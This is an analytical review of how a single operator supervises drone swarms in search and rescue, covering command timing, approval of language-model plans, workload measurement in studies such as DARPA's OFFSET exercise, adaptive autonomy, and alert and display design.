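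In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people each guided 40 simulated robots towards hidden targets. The operator broadcast a direction, which each robot misjudged by a random amount. Every two seconds, each robot averaged its direction with those of its neighbours, until connected robots were moving the same way. If the operator gave a new direction too early, it introduced new errors before the robots had averaged out the old ones.

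Each person did the task with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait to see what a command had done before they gave another, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. The experiment shows that waiting can keep a swarm together, but it doesn't show that waiting improves a search. A well-connected swarm can still be in the wrong place, and people found fewer targets with the delay.

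The theoretical case for waiting is stronger. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that waiting before giving a command can help in a class of linear systems, and gives a method for calculating the best time to give it.

A single drone is enough to illustrate why. Suppose its speed in metres per second is always one tenth of the remaining distance in metres, so that it slows down as it approaches its target. The operator has just sent it to a point 50 metres away and now wants it to stop at 25 metres. If the operator corrects the order immediately, the drone slows down early and takes 32 seconds to get within a metre of the new point. If the operator waits 7 seconds, the drone is already there:

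distance after 7 seconds = 50 × (1 − exp(−0.7)) = 25 metres

Few operators could do this calculation during a search, but *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to come close to the best timing. Displays that showed how close the robots were to agreement could improve people's performance.

For the twelve drones, settling time matters most when they are flocking or still dividing up cells by auction. If the operator redraws the search area every few seconds, the drones may keep bidding for cells instead of searching them. The software could delay a non-urgent order until the previous one has taken effect, and tell the operator why. A waypoint for a single drone usually doesn't need this delay.

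### When approval is worth the delay

Approval delays an order, but it can still save time overall. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, feedback added 76 seconds to the average mission. Suppose a team could restart every failed mission immediately, with undamaged drones. The expected time until one succeeded would then be:

expected time = average mission time / success rate

Without feedback this is 387 / 0.62, or 624 seconds. With feedback it is 463 / 0.94, or 493 seconds. Feedback would save about two minutes even if crashes did no damage.

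For a single order, approval saves time if

chance of catching a misread order × time the misread order would waste > time the check takes

If a misread order would waste 5 minutes and the check takes 20 seconds, approval is worthwhile when it catches a mistake in more than one order in fifteen. The threshold is lower if the drones can keep doing useful work during the check, and much lower if a mistake could cause a crash. If the model hardly ever misreads routine orders, the service could skip approval for those that are easy to reverse, such as searching a strip twice.

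Checking plans also takes up the operator's time. If the operator gives one order every 4 minutes and spends 20 seconds checking each plan, the checks take 8% of their time. In the earlier example, an operator with twelve drones and half the usual number of sightings was already busy 78% of the time, so approvals would bring the total to 86%. A tired operator may start approving plans without reading them, and the approval step would then still delay each order but no longer catch mistakes.

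The preview should draw the routes that the drones will actually receive, rather than rely on the model's description of them, so that the operator can spot a misread order. The rescaled coordinates in the early version of UAV-SwarmAgent would have been obvious on a map, but a written summary could still have looked correct because it named the right houses. LLM-CRF showed operators the code as well, but this is of little use to rescuers who can't read Python.

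Language models add a delay before the operator sees anything. In tests by Sautenkov and colleagues, planning, simulation and image checks together took a median of 135 to 180 seconds, depending on the model. *Chat with UAV* (2025) describes a survey in which 60 people with drone or robot experience watched clips of several control systems. They preferred the paper's language-model system overall, but its delay in complex tasks weakened that preference.

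Drawing an area and choosing a tactic is therefore probably the better default for routine searching, with typed goals for requests that no tactic covers. Orders to stop, climb or fly home need dedicated buttons that work without a language model or a preview. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 100 metres during a 20-second check, which could be too far if a rescue helicopter is coming in to land.

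## Measuring whether autonomy lowers workload

Giving drones more autonomy may not reduce the operator's workload, although rescue services usually expect it to. The operator may spend the freed time watching the software or doing other jobs. A service has to measure workload to find out, and different methods can produce conflicting results for the same operator at the same moment.

### Questionnaires, ratings, results and sensors

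| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, filled in after the task | How demanding the task felt as a whole | When the demand rose and fell |
| Short ratings during the task | Changes from one stage to the next | Peaks between ratings, or when the operator is too busy to answer |
| Task performance | Whether the search suffered | How close the operator was to their limit |
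| Body sensors | Changes within seconds, without interrupting | Whether work, stress or movement caused the change |

NASA-TLX asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Some researchers average the six ratings, as Yadav and colleagues did in their shepherding experiment, while others give more weight to the scales that mattered most in the task. These two methods can give different scores for the same ratings, which makes studies hard to compare. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) report an average weighted score of 57.5 out of 100 for operators who received advice from software. The unweighted average of the same operators' ratings is 49.6.

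Answers to the questionnaire also depend on what operators remember and know. Abioye, Landowska and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Human-Swarm Interaction based on Workload Measurement using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy*, point out that people tend to report whatever stood out. An operator who was moderately busy throughout a search could give the same score as one who was idle for 25 minutes and overwhelmed for three, although the second is more likely to have overlooked a sighting. An operator who dismissed the only image of the walker may also believe the search went well.

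Good performance can hide a high workload, because people often keep up by trying harder until they no longer can. Timing the operator's replies to routine radio calls can reveal the problem earlier, since people tend to let less urgent jobs slip first.

Sensors can track workload continuously. Giolando and Adams (2025), in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, estimated mental workload from heart rate, pupil size, blinking and background noise, and speech workload from the operator's voice. But light also changes pupil size, and stress raises heart rate. A 2015 paper cited by Hussein and colleagues calls workload measures "sensitive but divergent" in its title, and that description also fits the results when researchers used several of them in the field.

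### Two commanders and a town full of robots

The most ambitious field measurement of a swarm operator's workload comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

The final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Small drones and wheeled robots searched for printed tags that stood for people, explosives and clues. Some tags could "neutralise" a vehicle, which then had to be near a medic to rejoin the mission. On the main days the team had 81 to 93 physical vehicles, plus virtual ones that the commander controlled in the same way.

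Two commanders took turns. The one on duty could not see the real vehicles, and used a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers to give orders on a three-dimensional model of the town. Most orders were tactics, such as inspecting a building, and a central dispatcher could pick suitable vehicles nearby. The team also prepared mission plans in advance, so the commander could launch a whole phase with a few signals. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play. The vehicles planned their own routes, and on some tactics they shared positions to avoid one another. However, the dispatcher made the system closer to a centrally tasked fleet than to a self-organising swarm.

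The commander also wore a chest strap and a microphone, and a noise meter stood on the table. Every five seconds, software used the previous 30 seconds of data to estimate mental, physical, speech and hearing workload. It combined these estimates with a figure for visual workload to produce a score from 0 to 100. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload, and scores of 25 or less as underload.

Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) showed overload and none showed underload. Adams and colleagues give the overload share as 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. At one estimate every five seconds, the 377 estimates represent about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours.

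The share varied widely between shifts, and the number of vehicles explains little of the variation:

| Shift | Vehicles available | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 virtual | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 16:30 | 26 virtual | 0% |
| 14 November | Up to 93 physical, plus virtual | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 91 physical, 30 virtual | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | 81 physical, up to 125 virtual | 6.1% |
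| 18 November, 13:30, two commanders | 140 physical, 50 virtual | 0% |

The highest share of overload occurred in a hotel conference room, when one commander had 26 simulated vehicles. An hour and a half later, the other commander had the same number of vehicles and no overload.

### What caused the peaks

On 16 November, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the shift, and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. Overload made up 16.2% of the workload estimates in that period, compared with 4.7% in the rest of the shift.

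The commander launched a large part of the swarm at once, and many vehicles blocked one another. Normally the commander would have given them time to find a way around, but with visitors watching, the commander stepped in early and issued extra orders to clear the jam. The highest score, 70, came at 10:07, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still stuck and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been neutralised. The score peaked again between 10:20 and 10:25, when the commander sent out larger groups and caused more jams.

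The longest unbroken overload of that shift began at 10:43, after the visitors had left, and lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. The commander was trying to find out how many vehicles were active, how many were neutralised and how many drones needed new batteries. A better status display might have helped more than a quicker way to give orders.

The longest overload in the exercise came the next day and lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. The radio network kept failing, the team had restarted the system with 30 virtual vehicles, and the commander was trying to issue orders that didn't go through. Evidently, a small unresponsive swarm can be harder to supervise than a large responsive one. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that operators of their language-model system were under more pressure when a sequence of tasks failed and they had to go back to the model.

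The commanders' accounts fit this explanation. One felt overloaded when unable to rely on the dispatcher to choose vehicles. In one shift the dispatcher would assign real and virtual drones alike, so the commander had to select the virtual ones by hand, knowing a mistake could endanger the safety staff near the real ones. On another occasion the positions on the display were at least half a minute old, which the commander described as "flying blind". Both commanders also found it tiring to switch between the headset and conversations with people in the room.

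The sensor-based scores and the commander's own ratings differed at some of the peaks. At 10:43 on 16 November, as the long overload began, the sensor-based score averaged 61, but the commander's ratings gave a score of 39, the second lowest of the shift. The physical part of the sensor estimate was 63, although Adams and colleagues say the commander was not active enough to explain such a value. They attribute it to stress and fatigue, which raise heart and breathing rates. At 11:01 the mental, speech and hearing estimates were all within three points of their earlier values, but the physical estimate had fallen to 12, and the overall score was 51. Stress may therefore account for much of the longest overload on the busiest day.

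The commander's ratings could still be wrong. An observer asked for them about every ten minutes, and the longest overload of the exercise fell between two of these requests. A distraction prevented the only rating due during an earlier peak that day.

### Does it show that one person can supervise 100 robots?

The exercise is good evidence that a well-trained person can give orders to dozens of vehicles for two or three hours and, most of the time, not be overloaded. It does not show that a rescue service could assign 100 drones to one of its pilots.

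Both commanders had helped develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. They knew which faults were likely and could fix some of them during a mission. A rescue pilot who trains once a month would presumably find the same job harder, though nobody has measured by how much.

Sight is the sense a commander uses most, but the team could not measure visual workload because an eye tracker would not fit with the headset. They used an average from a model of a different task instead, so that part of the workload score was the same whether the commander was frantically searching the map or waiting. The noise meter also failed often. In the five shifts where it recorded anything useful, only 22% of the readings were good, and the team replaced the rest with random values around the average. The software had learned to recognise overload from people supervising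 a single simulated aircraft, so the threshold of 60 may not mark overload in someone commanding a swarm.

One person, the commander, gave the orders, but other people did much of the work of running the swarm. Safety staff watched the vehicles in the field, a crew changed drone batteries after 10 to 20 minutes of flight, someone else ran the dispatcher, and the researcher who collected the data also relayed messages.

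The figure of 100 also needs qualifying because it includes virtual vehicles. In the first 35 minutes on 16 November, the commander deployed 74 different physical vehicles, many of them more than once. The total passed 100 only after the visitors had left and the team had added the virtual vehicles, which could not block one another or crash.

The greatest difference from the forest search is that the vehicles were looking for printed tags. Software could read the tags and look up what they meant, so the commander didn't have to judge whether a warm shape was a person or a deer. In the forest, checking sightings from twelve drones could take 75% of the operator's time. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could raise the commander's workload. They also judged the missions successful without reporting how much the swarm found and missed, so their results can't show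 whether the commander's attention to the search suffered.

Adding a second commander seemed to help, but only one of the two wore sensors. On 18 November they split the town between them, and the one wearing sensors had no overload and felt the work was easier. The other felt it was harder, because there was more talking and it was sometimes unclear whose order had caused something near the boundary. If the other commander had worn the sensors, the shift might have looked like evidence against sharing the job.

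The exercise did not compare the swarm with a less autonomous one, so the evidence that autonomy lowered workload is indirect. The strongest sign is that the commanders felt overloaded whenever they had to choose vehicles by hand. A direct test would have the same people do the same job with and without the software's help.

### When software shares out the tasks

In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 pairs of people and six simulated drones. In each pair, one person planned the flights and the other watched the cameras. In half the runs, the planner assigned every drone by hand. In the other half, an algorithm proposed assignments, and the planner could change them.

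The researchers call this flexible autonomy, because control can shift between people and software during a mission. The algorithm, max-sum, passes messages between drones and the tasks they could do. Each message contains the best total value the group could achieve for each possible choice, and after several rounds every drone takes the choice with the highest total. If the planner requires drone 4 to go to the stream, the software deletes drone 4's other options and the remaining drones rearrange themselves. They also rearrange themselves when a drone drops out, but the software then prompts the planner to check the new plan.

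Three drones dropped out in half of the runs. The planners' average NASA-TLX scores were:

| | Assigning by hand | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No drones dropped out | 28.9 | 35.2 |
| Three drones dropped out | 31.0 | 29.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, the system lowered workload, but the table supports this only for runs in which drones dropped out, and only by 1.1 points. When no drones dropped out, planners found the job more demanding with the algorithm's help. Averaged over all runs, workload scores were 2.6 points higher with the algorithm, but this difference was not statistically significant. The algorithm's effect did depend significantly on whether drones dropped out.

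Planners clicked less with the algorithm in both situations, assigning drones by hand about 5 times per run instead of about 26. Counting only clicks would have suggested that the algorithm made the job much easier. Interviews suggest that the effort went into checking the algorithm's plans, which takes attention but no clicks. One planner kept an eye on the next assignment "just to make sure", and others disagreed with the algorithm's changes and reversed them. When drones dropped out, the algorithm presumably saved enough replanning to make up for the checking.

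Pairs didn't find significantly more targets with the algorithm. Most participants were university students doing short runs, so trained crews might check less, or know better what to check. The experiment also shows that work can move between partners. With the algorithm's help, planners spent more time helping the camera operator label targets, while some camera operators complained of boredom.

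Performance can also improve with little change in workload. Barr and colleagues had people supervise six drones in a simulated search of a town, with and without software that suggested what to do next. With advice, they found 20% more targets and covered 26% more ground. Their NASA-TLX workload scores hardly differed, at 57.5 with advice and 58.9 without. They adjusted the search settings about seven times per run with advice and about twice without, so they seem to have used the help to do more.

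For a rescue service, finding more people at the same workload could be better than lowering the workload. An operator who is coping well doesn't need an easier job. If the operator was already overloaded, though, the software would have failed to fix the problem it was bought for.

### When the number of drones changes

An operator's workload can depend on what they were doing a moment earlier. In their study of swarm size, Hunt and colleagues ran two experiments in which people rated their workload after short clips of simulated drones.

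In the first experiment, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the swarm grew or shrank by two drones between clips. Workload tended to stay raised after these small decreases, although one participant described relief at seeing fewer drones after trying so hard with more. Hunt and colleagues call this lingering effort "workload residue".

In the second experiment, 18 people saw the swarm suddenly grow or shrink by 4 to 16 drones. The residue was already weaker when four drones left, and it disappeared with changes of eight or more. Small changes made little difference to how accurately people named the colour of a missing drone, but after jumps of eight they were less accurate if the swarm had grown and more accurate if it had shrunk.

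Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could add drones gradually and use large changes to "shock" operators out of the residue. Adding drones gradually sounds sensible, but a deliberate shock is risky when the swarm is growing, because accuracy fell and several people described stress or panic.

Because the participants only watched, the lingering strain may not occur in a real search. In the forest, two drones leaving for fresh batteries might lower the operator's workload immediately, because those drones stop producing sightings. The finding is a more reliable guide to how to measure workload. If every operator tries the busiest version of a system first, some of the strain may carry over into the ratings of the next version, so half of them should start with the less busy one.

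### Autonomy that adjusts to the operator

If software can estimate workload during a mission, it could change how much the swarm does by itself. The swarm would take over some tasks when the operator was overloaded and return them when the operator had time.

Abioye and colleagues proposed measuring workload with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). A headband shines near-infrared light through the forehead and measures how much returns, which depends on the oxygen in the blood. More oxygenated blood in certain areas at the front of the brain is a sign of mental effort. fNIRS is less sensitive to movement than recordings of the brain's electrical activity, though movement and changing light can still disturb it.

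The researchers tested the measurement on one person, who was also one of them. This person first directed simulated drones one at a time, then used a heatmap that grouped drones and tasks together. The readings showed a trend towards more activity in a brain area involved in memory and decisions. The researchers had not yet connected the headband to the interface, so their work demonstrates a method of measurement but does not show whether adaptation helps. A review by Hirshfield, Wickens and colleagues (2023) found that fNIRS can distinguish levels of workload adequately, but that only a few studies were suitable for judging it in complex real tasks.

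Evidence from other kinds of work is more encouraging. In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson combines experiments from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry, and finds that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance. *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2019) reports that a robot's help improved performance more when a model of the person's physiological responses triggered it than when the robot imposed it. The timing of the help and its fit to the individual therefore seem to matter too.

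Timing is difficult because a sensor can detect overload only after it begins. If software needs 30 seconds of data and another 20 to rearrange the swarm, a 40-second peak ends before the change is complete. The operator then has too little to do, the software hands the tasks back, and the next peak begins. Separate thresholds for taking over tasks and returning them would reduce this switching. For example, the swarm could take over tasks after the workload score has been above 60 for a minute and return them only after it has been below 45 for five minutes.

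Giolando and Adams tried to predict workload instead. In their experiment, 64 people supervised one simulated aircraft while walking between two workstations, and the difficulty changed every seven and a half minutes. The software used only past estimates of overall workload to predict workload four minutes ahead. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the expected workload, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. Assuming that workload would stay the same gave 0.14. The software needed four minutes of history to do this well, and it may have benefited from the regular timetable, which no real search has. The expected workload also came from a model of the tasks, not from the participants.

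Even an accurate workload estimate doesn't show how the system should respond. During OFFSET's longest overload, the network was failing, and it would not have helped to hand more decisions to vehicles that couldn't receive orders. A commander's heart rate could also rise because the drones had just found someone, which is a bad time for software to take control away. For now, a rescue swarm could safely use workload estimates to delay routine messages or suggest calling a second operator. It should not use them to skip human approval for decisions that could hurt someone, such as flying down to a frightened person.

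### A measurement plan for the forest search

A workload test needs a specific question, such as whether the workload of the twelve drones' operator falls when the drones reassign unfinished cells themselves instead of asking for approval each time. Everything else should stay the same, including the detector, the number of drones and the help the operator gets from other people.

1. **Choose ordinary operators.** They should come from the service that will use the swarm, and should practise until their results stop improving. People who built the system can help with the training but should not be the test subjects.
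2. **Fly two comparable searches.** Each operator searches two similar patches of forest, one with each version. Half start with one version and half with the other. Dummies stand in for the walker, in places the operators don't know.
3. **Script the difficult moments.** In both searches, two drones drop out, three sightings arrive within half a minute while the incident commander calls, and ten minutes pass with almost nothing to do. The quiet spell matters because *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes how attention drifts during long routine monitoring, just before a rare hazard demands a fast response.
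4. **Ask briefly, then fully.** Someone asks for a rating from 1 to 7 every five minutes and after each scripted event, and records a missed answer as missed. The operator fills in NASA-TLX after each search, and the team reports all six ratings as well as the average.
5. **Log the work.** The software records when each sighting arrives, how long it waits, how long the check takes and whether the operator judges it correctly. It also records how long the operator takes to answer the radio.
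6. **Count everyone's time.** The team adds up the minutes that other people spend on plans, batteries, safety and repairs. A version that saves the operator five minutes but costs a colleague ten has moved the work elsewhere.

A heart-rate chest strap is a useful addition if it doesn't get in the way, especially for finding workload peaks that the ratings missed. The team should first record each operator's normal heart rate. Operators should rate stress separately from workload, and can rate both in a few seconds.

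The log matters most because an average doesn't show when sightings pile up. If 30 of the 84 expected sightings arrive within five minutes, checking them at 15 seconds each takes seven and a half minutes, which is 150% of the work one operator can do in that time. The team should therefore calculate the workload for the busiest five minutes as well as the average for the whole search.

The number of operators limits how small a change the test can detect. Suppose the difference between a person's two NASA-TLX scores typically varies by 15 points around the average difference (its standard deviation). The 95% margin of error is then:

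margin of error = t × 15 / √(number of operators)

Here t is a standard statistical factor, about 2.2 for 12 operators and 2.1 for 24. With 12 operators the margin is about 9.5 points, so an average improvement of 8 points could be due to chance. With 24 the margin is about 6.3 points, and the same improvement would probably be real. A service with only six operators can have each one repeat both versions several times. This gives a more precise estimate for those six people, but not for anyone the service hires later.

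Before the first flight, the service should also decide which results would justify the extra autonomy. It might require that operators miss no more dummies than before, that they review every sighting within a minute, and that either workload falls or the search improves. If the NASA-TLX score drops by 10 points but operators take longer to review sightings, they may have stopped paying attention, and the service should keep the approval step until it knows why.

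## Keeping the operator able to notice errors and step in

An operator with a comfortable workload can still miss a serious mistake. Suppose drone 7 misidentifies a tree stump as a person and circles it, leaving its strip along the stream unsearched. The operator may have forgotten that the strip was unfinished, or be too absorbed in drone 3's failing battery to look at the rest of the map. After forty quiet minutes, they may not be looking at all. They may also trust the swarm too much and accept the software's label without studying the image.

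Good automation can make all of these lapses more likely. According to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of earlier research, the more reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. Boredom is part of the reason. *Human Swarm Interface with Predictive AI for Onsite Incident Commander* (Jensen, Lundbo and Rønsholt, 2021) cites work arguing that operators who only monitor a system lose awareness because they turn to their phones. Similarly, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, reports that drivers who turn to other tasks while the car drives itself are less aware of the situation than people driving manually.

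### What happens when automation fails

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a trade-off in which more automation improves routine work and lowers workload, but people cope worse when the automation fails. The effect is named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The main evidence for it in the paper is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and calculated how closely the results correlated with that ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell.

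| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The losses were largest when automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In experiments with this kind of automation, the correlation between automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. Only two of these experiments seem to have measured that performance, though, so the figure is less reliable than it looks. If it is right, software that sorts possible sightings leaves the operator better prepared to take over than software that decides which ones to dismiss.

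Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubt that the trade-off applies to experts doing complex work. They had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full nuclear control-room simulator. Situation awareness rose with automation, and the expected loss of performance after a failure did not appear. They also point out, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, that 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used only students.

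Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve failed in the nuclear experiment but the software guiding the crews kept working, so nobody had to take over from failed automation. The awareness test covered which readings were important, not their current values. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less aware of what was happening. The reply is convincing about that experiment, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence from experts.

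A larger, more recent study, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), also used students. It had 204 of them manage simulated air traffic, typically with eight aircraft on the screen. For half the students, software moved aircraft out of each other's way, while for the other half it only highlighted pairs on converging paths at the same altitude and the student decided whether to act. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the less automated version resolved these missed conflicts faster.

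Students also resolved fewer of the conflicts the software missed when they had felt busier or more tired than usual. They caught more of these misses when they trusted the software more than usual, but in an earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, rising trust slowed people down, so high trust was not a reliable warning sign.

Giving all the work back to the operator can worsen performance. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment with several software agents in which people correctly identified significantly fewer targets under manual control than when the software asked for their consent or let them veto its actions.

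The trade-off is still an inference for swarms. Jamieson and Skraaning's table of experiments with non-students includes two that simulated drones. Neither found that automation changed situation awareness, and in one, more automation made routine performance worse. Researchers have shown that drone supervisors lose track of individual aircraft and accept false reports, but not that operators recover from failures more slowly when a swarm is more autonomous. A rescue service should still plan for slower recovery, because someone could die if it wrongly assumes that autonomy has no such effect.

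### How far a drone flies before the operator can stop it

Noticing a mistake helps only if there is still time to correct it. Suppose the operator needs 8 seconds to notice that a drone is going wrong, 10 to understand why and 5 to give a command, which then takes 1 second to arrive by radio:

8 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 24 seconds

24 seconds × 12 metres per second = 288 metres

For illustration, a drone might fly at 12 metres per second while crossing the forest to a new cell, covering 288 metres in 24 seconds. At its search speed of 5 metres per second, it would cover 120 metres in that time.

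The operator may also be busy. In the earlier queueing example, a sighting from one of the twelve drones waited 22.5 seconds on average. The same wait here would raise the total to 46.5 seconds, during which the drone would fly 558 metres. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, problems went unnoticed for 264 seconds on average. If that delay replaced the 8 seconds, the drone would fly almost 3.4 kilometres, far enough to leave the forest.

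Better displays can shorten some of these steps. If a sound cut the time to notice from 8 seconds to 2, and a clear image cut the time to understand from 10 to 4, the drone would fly 144 metres instead of 288. Even if noticing and understanding took no time, the command and the radio delay would still take 6 seconds, during which the drone would fly 72 metres.

| Error, at 12 metres per second | Time before it does harm | Who has to deal with it |
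|---|---|---|
| A branch is 15 metres ahead | About 1 second | The drone |
| Two drones approach head-on from 100 metres apart | About 4 seconds | The drones |
| Closed airspace is 200 metres ahead | 17 seconds | The drone |
| A drone is flying to the wrong cell, 600 metres away | 50 seconds | The operator, if free |
| A drone is circling a tree stump | Minutes | The operator |
| The map wrongly shows the stream as searched | Until the commander sends the ground team elsewhere | The operator, if the map shows how poor the images were |

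The operator can correct errors that waste search time or leave ground unsearched, but the drones must have automatic safeguards that prevent crashes and airspace violations without human input.

If the swarm acts unless the operator objects, the veto period must also last at least the same 24 seconds. A 30-second veto period, like the one Cummings and Mitchell tested, would leave 6 seconds to spare, so an operator in the middle of a 15-second image check could easily miss the deadline.

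### What happens when people watch several drones

Three experiments, all with simulated drones, tested ways of telling an operator what a group of drones is doing and what it has found. Each showed both a benefit and a drawback.

The drawback is clearest in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. They recorded five 90-second videos of a search by four drones that changed their behaviour and gave reasons on the screen. For example, a drone would fly lower and slower and explain that it had detected mist. Seventy-eight people recruited online watched one video each, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. Each video stopped after an explanation, and the viewers described what was happening.

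When two drones reported events at the same time, 64% of the online viewers followed both if the explanations were brief, compared with 48% if they were detailed. With roughly 16 viewers per video, that is a difference of only two or three people. It is more worrying that only 25% of those given detailed explanations recognised that one drone had stopped searching and begun to track a person, while 87% noticed the other drone's report of mist. The 25% is hard to reconcile with the 48% who supposedly understood both events, but by either figure at least half of these viewers lost track of part of the search.

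False reports misled both groups. In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person and tracked it, and five of the seven experienced viewers believed that someone was there. Online viewers answered 23% of questions about that video correctly, compared with 62.5% for a video in which a drone correctly reported mist. Of the viewers who saw the false sighting, 81% had looked at the drone's camera picture or said they wanted to. When two events happened at once, only about 20% looked at both pictures.

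Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment shows that an explanation doesn't protect people from a confident mistake. They conclude that explanations made over-trust worse, but the experiment can't show this because every video included some kind of explanation.

*Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues, 2024) tested a heatmap that shaded the map to show where a missing person was likely to be. Ten Swedish rescue professionals, mostly trained drone pilots, supervised two simulated searches of about ten minutes each, one with the heatmap and one without. The researchers froze the screen at unexpected moments and asked questions such as which drone had caused an alert. The professionals answered 54% of the questions correctly. They did worst on questions about what the current situation meant, answering 47% correctly.

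The paper reports that the heatmap lowered workload and increased trust, but the evidence is weak. The researchers didn't test whether the small drop in workload could be due to chance. They compared answers to twelve statements about trust and found a significant difference for only one. Twelve independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance 46% of the time.

The interviews are more useful. Some pilots found it hard to watch the heatmap while a drone was failing, so they were likely to neglect the most promising areas at those times. The heatmap also had no effect on the flight path, and one pilot wanted to begin the search where the map was darkest. Several were frustrated that they could do little except order an emergency landing or abort the mission. They wanted to be able to send a single drone home or stop it over a possible sighting.

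Better images helped people to judge sightings but left them less time. Abioye and colleagues, who let half of their participants request sharper pictures, counted how often each group was right:

| | Blurry images only | Sharper images on request |
|---|---|---|
| Images judged | 720 | 656 |
| Judged correctly | 73% | 87% |
| Real casualties dismissed | 83 | 49 |

Participants requested a sharper picture for 47% of the images they judged. They correctly judged 86% of the images for which they didn't request one, probably because they could save the difficult ones for a closer look. But they judged fewer images, which helps to explain why they didn't find significantly more casualties overall. Operators can miss a casualty because they wrongly dismiss an image or because they don't have time to open it. Sharper pictures are therefore most valuable for doubtful sightings in places where a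 casualty is likely to be, and a service shouldn't make operators request them for every warm object.

### Choosing which changes trigger an alert

The results suggest interrupting the operator only for events that need a decision. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend giving priority to uncertain actions and to those that could jeopardise the mission. The forest swarm could follow that advice like this:

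| Change | What the operator sees or hears |
|---|---|
| A drone needs a person to take control | A sound, and a flashing symbol beside the drone |
| A drone has found a likely person | A sound, and an image that opens beside the map |
| The swarm has left ground unsearched or changed its plan | A mark on the map that stays until the operator acknowledges it |
| A drone has slowed down for mist, or gone to change its battery | A small symbol and an entry in the log |

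Some evidence supports the flashing symbol. Six of the seven experienced viewers noticed when a drone in one of the videos needed manual control. The operator also shouldn't have to spot a missing drone by eye. Hunt and colleagues had participants do this, but note that software could often report real failures automatically.

Whether a sighting should interrupt the operator depends on how common sightings are. Jensen and colleagues had ten engineering students search for people in the water with three versions of a tablet display. One had no automatic detection, one announced detections with an intrusive pop-up, and one used a less intrusive message. Both versions with detection lowered workload, and the students performed best with the pop-up. In the forest, the twelve drones flag about three possible sightings a minute, nearly all of them false. A pop-up for each would be too disruptive,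 so only the most likely ones should pop up, while the rest wait in a list.

Some combinations of faults deserve a higher priority than each fault would alone. Xu and colleagues give the example of a drone with a low battery that has also lost its satellite position. Either fault alone may leave time to finish another task, but a drone with both could run out of power before anyone works out where it is.

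Operators should also be able to read alerts after they leave the screen. The Swedish pilots complained that messages came too often and disappeared before they could read them, and one asked for a scrolling log. In the forest, a log would let the operator deal with drone 3's battery and then read that drone 7 had stopped searching the stream.

### Showing what the swarm doesn't know

How much detail a display shows should depend on the possible consequences of a decision as well as the software's confidence in it. If details appear only when confidence is low, the operator can't see the evidence behind a confident mistake. In some of their videos, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang left out the longer explanation when a drone's confidence was high. In one of these, the drone reported mist that wasn't there, and only two of the seven experienced viewers noticed the mistake. An operator needs to see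 the picture behind any claim that a drone has found the walker, even if the software's confidence is 99%.

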